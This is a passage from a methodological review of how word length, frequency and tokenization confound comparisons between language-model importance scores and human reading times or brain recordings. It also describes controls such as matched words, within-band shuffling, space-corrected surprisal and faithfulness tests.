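Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools, which both rise on hot days. The two had a correlation of 0.49 over 120 days. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced it to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4, reduced it only to 0.33. The false link was significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

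More data makes the false result more likely, because the remaining correlation is a real feature of the measurements and a larger sample detects it more easily. With 1,000 independent words, a true correlation of zero would produce a value as large as 0.16 less than once in a million samples. Westfall and Yarkoni give error rates for a test that should be wrong 5% of the time:

| Sample size | Correlation of the confound with predictor and outcome | Error rate at reliability 0.8 | Error rate at reliability 0.4 |
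|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.5 | 9% | 20% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 16% | 48% |
| 30,000 | 0.2 | 25% | 76% |

In these cases both the predictor and the control contain errors. The reading corpora in this field often have tens of thousands of observations or more, so an importance score can have a small p-value even if the control for frequency was inadequate.

Two noisy measures of a single quantity can also both look significant, as in the earlier example of frequency and surprisal. According to Westfall and Yarkoni, this happens more than 65% of the time if each measure has a reliability of 0.8, the quantity has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and there are 300 observations.

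One recommended approach is structural equation modeling, which treats true frequency as an unobserved variable and the count as a noisy measurement of it. With only one count per word, researchers can't estimate the count's reliability from the data, so they have to assume a value. They should repeat the analysis for a range of values to see whether the conclusion changes.

This check can be roughly applied to the agreement between BERT's saliency and human reading times. Using the published averages and an assumed correlation of −0.7 between length and frequency, controlling for both leaves a correlation of 0.32 in ZuCo and 0.18 in GECO. If the frequency counts have a reliability of 0.8, correcting for their errors raises these values to 0.34 and 0.19, so those errors do not seem to explain the remaining agreement. With length held constant, frequency is almost unrelated to reading times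 in ZuCo and to saliency scores in GECO, so it can explain little of the agreement in either dataset.

Length could explain all of the agreement if the reliability of the letter count were only 0.79 for ZuCo (0.54 / 0.68) and 0.83 for GECO (0.45 / 0.54). Each value is the correlation that length alone would produce, divided by the observed correlation. The letter count is probably more reliable than that as a measure of a word's width on the screen. It is a poorer measure of how many subword tokens a word has, so the baseline should include a separate term for the number of tokens.

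### Frequency estimated from the model itself

Researchers usually take contextual surprisal from a language model and frequency from a separate word list. Hopton and colleagues object that the two then describe different bodies of language, and propose three principles for estimating unigram surprisal:

- Best estimate: the value should be close to the word's true probability in the kind of text that the corpus represents.
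- Cognitive plausibility: the value should be close to the probability that a reader's own sense of the language gives to the word. Psychologists have judged this by how well frequencies predict the time people need to recognise single words, and subtitles do better on this test than edited publications.
- Consistent distribution: unigram and contextual surprisal should come from the same language model.

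The principles can conflict, because the most accurate estimate of a word's frequency may not be the closest to readers' expectations. Hopton and colleagues focus on the third principle, which they say no existing method satisfied.

A language model does not store word frequencies, but researchers can estimate them by having it generate text and counting the words. This works badly for rare words. Fewer than half of the distinct Finnish words in the reading data appeared even in 10 million short texts generated by mGPT.

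Their improved estimator also generates texts, but it averages the probability the model gives the word at each point where a word could begin. Suppose the model gives "coriander" a probability of 0.003 at one of 1,000 such points and almost zero at the others. The estimate is then about 3 per million, even if the word never appears in the texts. With 100 to 500 generated texts, this estimator had 10 to 13 times less variance than counting.

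Lower variance also reduces a bias in surprisal. If a word's true probability is 0.001 and an estimator gives 0.0005 half the time and 0.0015 the other half, the average probability is right, but the average surprisal is 10.17 bits instead of 9.97. This is because an underestimate changes the logarithm more than an overestimate of the same size.

For "salt" and "coriander", the two sources of frequency give these values:

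| Word | Unigram surprisal, wordfreq | Unigram surprisal, mGPT | PMI, wordfreq | PMI, mGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| salt | 14.62 | 19.63 | 11.66 | 16.67 |
| coriander | 20.10 | 31.52 | 11.52 | 22.94 |

With mGPT's own frequencies, the context makes "salt" about 100,000 times more likely than usual and "coriander" about 8 million times more likely, rather than about 3,000 times for both.

Hopton and colleagues take this difference as a sign of the error that mismatched sources can cause. But the mGPT estimate for "coriander" is doubtful. It is about one occurrence in 3 billion words, compared with roughly one in a million in wordfreq. Part of the gap arises because mGPT generates text in many languages, which makes every English word look rarer. If that accounts for the 5-bit rise for "salt", the same correction still leaves "coriander" about 85 times rarer than in wordfreq. The remaining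 gap may arise because a few hundred short texts can easily contain no passage about cooking. Hopton and colleagues acknowledge that words confined to rare contexts need much larger samples, and they developed a variant that draws on 40 million texts and balances the languages.

Their reanalysis of gaze durations in 11 languages compared the two sources of frequency. The table shows the average gain over a baseline with only random effects, in thousandths per observation, for the estimator that uses 500 texts:

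| Predictors added | Frequency from wordfreq | Frequency from mGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 39.6 | 38.3 |
| PMI | 10.3 | 12.2 |
| Contextual surprisal | 21.1 | 21.1 |
| Frequency and contextual surprisal | 42.6 | 41.3 |
| Frequency and PMI | 43.0 | 41.5 |

PMI predicted gaze durations significantly better with mGPT's frequencies in every version of the new estimator, and this was the only consistent change. Frequency still predicted them better than contextual surprisal did, by nearly the same margin. With mGPT's frequencies, adding contextual surprisal to frequency raises the gain by 3.0, while adding frequency to contextual surprisal raises it by 20.2. The last two rows differ slightly because the regressions use splines. In a linear regression they would be identical, for the reason given earlier.

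None of these regressions includes word length, so they attribute to frequency much of what length explains. The comparison shows that mismatched sources did not create frequency's lead, but it cannot show how large that lead would be among words of equal length.

### Units that do not match

In eye-tracking data, a word is usually everything between two spaces, including any punctuation. A frequency list such as wordfreq strips the punctuation, so "coriander." has the same frequency as "coriander". GPT-2 often makes the period a separate token and splits "don't" into "don" and "'t".

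The mismatch can produce agreement between reading times and importance scores. Readers tend to spend longer around commas, according to studies that Kiegeland and colleagues cite. If a researcher adds up the scores of all tokens between two spaces, a word followed by a comma also gets the comma's score. The comma then raises both the reading time and the importance score, and a frequency list without punctuation cannot correct for it. Some studies exclude all words with punctuation attached, which avoids the problem but discards data.

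Spaces cause a less visible error in a word's surprisal, defined earlier as the sum of its tokens' surprisals. The sum accounts for the probability of the letters but leaves out the probability that the word ends after them. In most current models, a space belongs to the token that follows it, so the model predicts the end of a word only when it predicts the next word.

Oh and Schuler (2024), in *Leading Whitespaces of Language Models' Subword Vocabulary Pose a Confound*, give the example "I was a matron in France". GPT-2 splits "matron" into "mat" and "ron". The probability of "matron" is the probability of "mat" times the probability of "ron" given "mat", so it cannot exceed the probability of "mat", even though "I was a mat" makes little sense. When the text is "I was a mat in France", the model still assigns a high probability to "ron" after "mat", which raises the surprisal of "in".

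The correction moves the probability of each space to the word before it:

$$p(w \mid c) = p_{\text{tokens}}(w \mid c) \times \frac{p(\text{space} \mid c, w)}{p(\text{space} \mid c)}$$

Here $c$ is the preceding context, and $p(\text{space})$ is the total probability of all tokens that begin with a space. Suppose the previous word was certain to have ended, "mat" has a token probability of 0.002, and the model then gives only a 1% chance to a new word. The corrected probability of "mat" is 0.00002, so its surprisal rises from 9.0 to 15.6 bits, and the surprisal of "in" falls by the same 6.6 bits.

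Pimentel and Meister (2024) independently derived the same correction in *How to Compute the Probability of a Word*. They found that it significantly changed the measured values in two earlier analyses but not the conclusions. Oh and Schuler found that the correction worsened the fit to reading times in Natural Stories and Dundee, while Pimentel and Meister found small improvements in the same two corpora. Oh and Schuler suspect that the different baselines explain the disagreement. With the correction, they still found that smaller models fit better at the end of training and that the fit peaked at around 1,000 training steps.

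Kiegeland and colleagues consider the correction too crude because it relies on fixed markers of where words begin. A comma separates two words in "end, he said" but belongs inside the number in "1,000". They argue that researchers should choose their units first and then convert the model's probabilities to match. To show what depends on the choice, they went back to the raw eye movements of 46 people reading 12 English texts and assigned each fixation to units of several kinds. For each kind, they recomputed length, frequency and surprisal with GPT-2. The table shows the gain from adding surprisal, in thousandths per observation:

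| Unit | First fixation | Gaze duration | Total reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 tokens | 0.55 | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| Words between spaces, each with the space before it | 0.28 (not significant) | 1.41 | 3.00 |
| Words between spaces, each with the space after it | 0.63 | 1.68 | 2.91 |
| Words with most punctuation split off | 0.81 | 2.13 | 3.24 |
| Single characters | 0.11 (not significant) | 0.09 (not significant) | 0.10 (not significant) |

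The gains can't be used to rank the units, because each row has different observations and a different baseline. But the second and third rows divide the text into the same words, and moving the space from one word to the next changes whether surprisal has a significant effect on first fixations.

Importance scores are not probabilities, so they have no equivalent of the space correction. A researcher can still make the units match by giving punctuation its own region in the eye-tracking data, or by adding a baseline term that marks words with punctuation attached.

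### What to report

A comparison between importance scores and reading times should show readers which control changes the result. The most useful way to do this is to report the gain over each of a series of baselines, starting with length and position and then adding frequency and contextual surprisal. Readers can then use the result with or without the frequency control, depending on whether they regard frequency as a confound or as part of prediction.

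Several other details also affect the conclusion:

- **The baseline in full.** This includes the formula, the number of preceding words, the random effects, the source of the frequencies and whether the effects are straight lines or curves.
- **The units.** A study should say how it treats skipped words, punctuation and spaces, and whether it adds up, averages or takes the maximum of token scores. The result should hold with more than one of these methods.
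- **The size of the effect.** A coefficient in milliseconds per standard deviation, next to those of length and frequency, is easier to judge than a gain in log-likelihood.
- **Uncertainty across texts.** For words with the space after them, Kiegeland and colleagues' gain in total reading time had a p-value below 0.001 in a test that treated observations separately. When they resampled the 12 texts instead, the 95% interval ran from −0.16 to 5.35 thousandths, which includes zero.
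- **Sensitivity to errors in frequency.** The analysis should cover a range of assumed reliabilities and give the value at which the effect of the importance score disappears.

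## Controlling by choice of words, shuffling and experiment

A regression removes the effects of length and frequency only if its equation describes them correctly. Researchers can avoid relying on such an equation by comparing words that barely differ in length and frequency, or by changing the text or the model and measuring the effect.

### Matched words

The simplest of these controls compares only words that are alike in length, frequency and number of subword tokens:

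1. For every word in the corpus, record the number of letters, the frequency and the number of tokens in the model's own tokenizer.
2. Pair each word with another from the same sentence that has the same number of letters and tokens, and a frequency within, say, 25%.
3. Count how often the word with the higher importance score also has the longer reading time.

If length, frequency and splitting produced all of the agreement, the result would be about 50%. With 1,000 independent pairs, the standard error is 1.6 percentage points, so even 55% would be good evidence that another property contributes.

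Matching requires no assumption about the shape of an effect, because two eight-letter words share whatever effect their length has on reading time. In the earlier example of curved effects, every word had a different length, so matching would leave no pairs to compare and would not produce a false result.

Matching excludes most words because they have no partner. In the soup sentence, "soup" and "with" are equally long but differ greatly in frequency, and so do "The" and "was". Looking for partners in other sentences reintroduces differences between sentences. The pairs that do exist are mostly short, common words such as "with" and "from", so the result provides little evidence about words like "coriander". Wider bands keep more words but allow more variation within a pair, and errors in the word counts cause errors in the matches. Word class can also differ within a pair unless researchers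 match on it too, which leaves fewer pairs.

Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, used a simpler version, restricting the analysis to one kind of word at a time. To measure how similarly two models represent a word, they found its ten nearest neighbours in each model and calculated the overlap, moving from common to rare words in windows of 500. The overlap was larger for common words. This trend persisted when they used only words that every model reads as a single token, and again when they used only one part of speech. Neither splitting words into tokens nor the mix of word classes therefore explains the trend, although neither check holds the number of letters constant.

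Bangachev and colleagues attribute the trend to noise, because a model has fewer examples from which to learn a rare word. Their data fit a noise level proportional to one over the square root of frequency, so a word four times as common has half the noise. If importance scores are also noisier for rare words, the noise alone could make agreement with readers weaker for those words. Results for each frequency band would then be more informative than one average.

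### Grammar tests with rare words

Researchers who write their own test sentences can choose the words in advance. White and Arase (2026), in *FreqBLiMP*, did this for BLiMP, a collection of English grammar tests. Each test is a pair of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as "these dealerships" and "this dealerships", and a model passes if it gives the correct sentence the higher probability. For each of BLiMP's 67 constructions, they generated 1,000 pairs with nouns, verbs and adjectives from each of three frequency bands:

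| Band | Occurrences per million words | Words per sentence | Tokens per sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 3 to 316 | 7.84 | 9.73 |
| Rare | 0.25 to 1.6 | 7.95 | 12.79 |
| Very rare | 0.016 to 0.16 | 7.86 | 14.00 |

Both sentences in a pair use words from the same frequency band, so a general penalty for rare words largely cancels out. The penalty was large. The average log-probability per word fell by 2.58 from the most common words to the rarest, a factor of about 13 in probability if the logarithms are natural. But accuracy fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points from the common to the very rare band, across seven models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, Gemma 4 and Mistral families.

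The sentences with very rare words also have over 40% more tokens, which could have caused the drop by itself. White and Arase therefore matched common and very rare pairs of the same construction by their number of tokens:

| Matching | Pairs kept | Mean drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1.5 points |
| Within one token | 33.6% | 2.4 points |
| Exact | 20.7% | 2.7 points |

The drop remained, so the extra tokens do not explain it. But the increase from 1.5 to 2.7 points does not measure the effect of tokens, because exact matching discards four-fifths of the pairs and keeps a different selection for each model. White and Arase treat the analysis as a robustness check, not a controlled estimate.

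Changing a word's frequency also changes how familiar its combinations with other words are. In the common band, 17.7% of the closely linked word pairs, such as a verb and its object, never occurred together in a large corpus of American English, compared with 86.3% in the very rare band. White and Arase checked the effect of familiarity separately by comparing sentences of the same construction and frequency band. Accuracy was only slightly lower in the quarter with the least familiar combinations (75.8%) than in the quarter with the most familiar (78.0%).

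Rare words also affect people's judgments. Three native speakers judged 720 pairs from 12 constructions. In the constructions where the models' accuracy had declined, the share of "cannot decide" answers rose from 15.6% for common words to 32.5% for very rare ones, and more than half of these answers cited unknown words. When people did decide, their accuracy fell from 97.7% to 87.7%. For example, judging one very rare pair requires knowing that "readjusted" can be passive and "flounced" cannot. Excluding pairs that fewer than two judges supported reduced the models' decline on the judged items from 6.7 to 4.2 points, so unclear sentences explain part of the decline. A reading experiment with such words would partly measure readers' vocabulary.

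English does not have enough suitable words for some constructions. One test needs verbs that behave like "believe" in "believe there to be a problem". None of the verbs in its correct sentences were in the very rare band, so White and Arase had to use more common ones.

### The same word in different sentences

Another way to hold length and frequency fixed is to follow a single word through several sentences. One subtracts the word's average reading time from each of its reading times, does the same for its importance scores, and correlates the differences. In this invented example, two words occur three times each:

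| Word | Reading time (ms) | Difference from word's average | Score | Difference from word's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| soup | 220 | −20 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| soup | 240 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| soup | 260 | 20 | 0.18 | −0.01 |
| coriander | 430 | −20 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| coriander | 450 | 0 | 0.28 | −0.02 |
| coriander | 470 | 20 | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The correlation between reading times and scores across all six rows is 0.96, but the correlation between the differences is zero. The scores separate "coriander" from "soup" but contain no information about which sentence makes either word harder to read.

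This comparison controls for every property that stays with the word, including its spelling and usually its number of tokens. Portillo López's regression on Spanish reading times is similar, but it tests surprisal instead of importance scores.

Subtracting each word's average removes the effect of length, but it also removes any agreement between readers and the model about lasting differences between words. If "coriander" matters more than "soup" for both in every sentence, this method cannot detect it. A result of zero therefore means that readers and the model do not respond alike to context, though they may still agree about the words in general. Context also has its own confounds, such as the word's position and the length of the word before it. Words that recur often in ordinary text are mostly function words, so a good test of content words usually needs sentences written for the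 purpose.

### Shuffling within bands

Shuffling scores only among similar words preserves most of the effects of length and frequency, unlike Hollenstein and Beinborn's test against chance. A researcher can sort the words into groups by length, frequency and number of tokens, shuffle the scores within each group, and recompute the correlation with reading times. The average correlation over many repetitions shows how much agreement group membership alone produces.

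In the soup sentence, "The", "was" and "with" form a group of short, common words, "seasoned" and "coriander" form a group of long, rare ones, and "soup" is alone. Shuffling the scores within these groups gives 12 possible arrangements. Their average Spearman correlation with the reading times is 0.86, compared with 0.94 for the actual scores, and four of the 12 do at least as well as the actual arrangement. Nearly all of the agreement therefore remains when differences in score between similar words are scrambled.

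The width of the groups affects the result. If the groups are too wide, longer words within a group may still have both longer reading times and higher scores. Shuffling removes this leftover effect of length, which then looks like real agreement. If the groups are too narrow, many words, like "soup", are alone in their group. Shuffling never moves their scores, so any real agreement about them wrongly counts as an effect of the groups. Repeating the analysis with several widths would reveal both problems.

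Exchanging scores between sentences would put enough words in each group, but the sentences would need similar numbers of words, because each word's share depends on sentence length. For GPT-style models, the words should also have similar positions. None of the comparisons between importance scores and reading times described above used this test. It requires only the scores and reading times that such studies already have, and it takes very little computing time.

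### Untrained and briefly trained models

A copy of the model with random parameters has the same tokenizer and architecture but has learned nothing. If its importance scores agree with data from readers, the agreement must come from how the tokenizer splits words, word position or the scoring method. Wu and colleagues, for example, compared trained and untrained models.

Subtracting the untrained copy's correlation from the trained model's does not give the contribution of learning, because correlations are not additive. A better analysis would use the untrained copy's scores, averaged over several random starting points, as a control variable. Even then, the remainder would include what the trained model has learned about word frequency.

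A copy of the model saved early in training could help control for frequency. The smallest Pythia model after 128 steps, for example, has learned how common words are but little about context. If the early copy's importance scores agreed with readers as well as the finished model's do, knowledge of context would not be needed to explain the agreement. This control is available only for models whose developers published early checkpoints. Those who regard frequency as part of prediction would also say that the control removes too much.

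### Replacing a word with a matched one

Many importance scores depend on what happens when a word is absent or hidden. Deleting a word shortens the sentence, and deleting a long word may remove several tokens at once. To avoid this, one can replace the word with others of the same length, frequency, number of tokens and, where possible, word class. If $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the model's answer $y$ for the text $x$, and $r_1, \ldots, r_K$ are the replacements for word $j$, the score is the average change:

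$$I_j = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left| \, p(y \mid x) - p(y \mid x_{j \to r_k}) \, \right|$$

A model could be asked to judge whether the tablets are safe from the earlier sentence "A spokesperson said the tablets were not safe". Replacing "not" with "all", which is also short and very common, should reverse the model's answer. Replacing "spokesperson" with "commissioner", which is also 12 letters long and fairly rare, should hardly affect it. "Not" would then get the higher score, even though many readers skip it.

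Replacing "soup" with "lamb" changes the sentence less than replacing it with "tent" would, so the formula averages over several replacements. With ten replacements for each word, a 20-word sentence takes 200 extra runs of the model. Names and technical terms may have no good match.

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses matched replacement to test whether models process common and rare words by different internal mechanisms. The study tested five sizes of Pythia, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on copying a word. Each prompt consisted of five words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five words again, after which the model had to predict the target. All the words in a prompt were lowercase single tokens from the same frequency band. Four bands had 703 words each and identical distributions of word length. A fifth, rarer band had only 97 suitable words, so the researchers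 excluded it from the main analysis.

They then looked for a circuit, a small set of connections between the model's components that is enough to perform the task. They made a second version of each prompt, replacing the repeated five words with random words from the same frequency band. They then substituted the signal from the second version into each connection in turn, and discarded the connection if the output barely changed. Because the new words were as common as the old ones, any change in the output came from the loss of the repetition, not from a change in frequency.

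The circuits for different bands differed more than repeated searches within one band did, though only slightly. Measured as shared connections divided by all connections in either circuit, the overlap was 0.013 to 0.032 lower between bands. This could suggest separate mechanisms for rare and common words, but two further experiments count against it:

- The researchers took the connections common to all circuits and added those found for only one band. The additions improved accuracy on the other bands by 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
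- They transplanted internal signals from a prompt in one band to a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output switched to the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the two prompts came from the same band.

The circuits thus look different but function the same way. A small advantage of 0.016 to 0.029 in accuracy remained for a connection's own band, but it disappeared when the researchers replaced the signals with zeros and was not statistically significant when they replaced them with averages. These results come mainly from one copying task, with a smaller replication on subject-verb agreement, and do not rule out specialization in finer parts of the model.

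### Comparisons with brain recordings

Some studies compare models with brain activity instead of reading times. Length and frequency can interfere in the same way, because long and rare words may affect both the recordings and the model. Three such studies used different controls:

- Oota, Çelik and colleagues (2023), in *Speech language models lack important brain-relevant semantics*, removed simple features from the models' internal vectors before using them to predict fMRI recordings. Six people had read and listened to the same stories. The text features were the number of letters, the number of words and the spread of word lengths in each scan of about two seconds.
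- *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* used importance scores to predict fMRI recordings of 147 people listening to stories. It tested whether the scores added anything to a baseline of sound frequencies, loudness and word rate, the number of words per scan.
- Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, compared the internal vectors of six small models with recordings from electrodes and magnetic sensors. The controls included random features, features shifted in time and text with its words in a different order.

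Oota and colleagues have the best control for length. They remove only the linear effects of length and the other features, but the step that predicts brain activity is also linear, so little of these features' influence should remain. Removing them had a minimal effect on how well text models predicted activity in the regions that handle later stages of language processing, but in the visual and auditory regions these features explained all of the text models' success. They did not remove word frequency, so it could still contribute to the result in the language regions.

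The study of importance scores did not directly control for word length or word frequency. Word rate covers part of the effect of length, because long words take longer to say, so fewer fit into a scan. The scores explained variance beyond the baseline in both the auditory cortex and higher regions, but word frequency could account for some of it.

One of its findings shows that such an alignment may require little information. The researchers also computed separate scores for each layer of the models. In the last layer, nearly all of the score went to the most recent word, whatever it was. Because they added up the values of all the words in a scan, the last layer's scores were close to a simple word count. Yet these scores were the best predictor for a large share of the locations in every language region examined. The test against sound and word rate covered only the scores for the whole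 model, not those for single layers.

Jia names word frequency as one reason a model might predict brain activity, but none of the listed controls matches words on length or frequency. The study tested the models on prediction and on three stricter criteria. Of 414 comparisons on prediction, 196 beat a baseline of nuisance variables, but none of those 196 also beat the best of the other controls by the study's rules. In the final analysis, Jia attributes all 146 results to the controls. The method can detect real structure, since it found a signal planted in simulated data, and one person's brain activity on one occasion matched the pattern from another.

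However, the test is very strict, because Jia compares each model with the best of up to eight controls. If a model were only as good as all eight and the scores were equally noisy, it would come first only one time in nine, and a model with a small real advantage would often lose too. When Jia used the average of the three best controls instead, 25 of the 414 comparisons passed. The models also had at most 1.7 billion parameters. The results are a good reason to distrust raw prediction scores, but they do not identify length or frequency as the cause.

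### Testing whether a score is faithful

Even a perfect control for length and frequency would not show whether a score describes the model. Suppose someone presented the reading times of one group of people as a model's importance scores. These scores would agree closely with a second group's reading times, even among words matched for length and frequency, although nobody had run the model.

Tests of faithfulness, which intervene on the model or its input, also need to control for length and frequency. Replacing long, rare words may disturb a model more than replacing short, common ones, whatever the words mean. A score that simply favored long words could then pass the test. The remedy is to compare two sets of replacements. If $x_{\text{top}}$ is the text with its highest-scoring words replaced, and $x_{\text{matched}}$ is the text with an equal number of low-scoring words of the same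 length and frequency replaced, the test is:

$$F = p(y \mid x_{\text{matched}}) - p(y \mid x_{\text{top}})$$

For example, a model might give its answer a probability of 0.90 for the original text, 0.80 after the matched replacements and 0.50 after replacing the top words. Then $F$ is 0.30, so the top words affect the model's answer more than their length and frequency would suggest. If $F$ were zero, the score would be no better than choosing words by length and frequency, even if it agreed well with readers.

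The intervention also has to match the explanation exactly. The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* consist of particular connections, but many earlier studies tested circuits by leaving all of a selected component's outgoing connections intact. When the researchers tested the shared core of their circuits this way, its accuracy was 0.22 to 0.85 higher than with only the selected connections. In the largest model, most of the core's apparent success came from connections outside it.

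Brain recordings cannot replace such tests. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, two scores based on gradients predicted brain activity better than a score based on intervention, which measures how the output changes when a word is removed or masked. Intervening does not guarantee a more faithful score, since removing a word can leave an unnatural sentence, but brain activity cannot show which score is more faithful. The researchers advise against treating alignment with the brain as validation on its own, and they leave its relation to faithfulness for future work.

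The clearest test uses a model whose workings are known in advance. The circuit researchers trained small transformers to either copy an answer from the prompt or ignore the prompt and answer from memory, depending on a cue. Switching off components confirmed that six of the trained models used different parts for the two tasks, and the circuit method then detected the difference. Importance scores could be tested the same way by training a classifier on texts in which a short, common word such as "also" always decides the label. Once interventions had confirmed that the classifier relied on "also", a faithful score would have to rank that word first.
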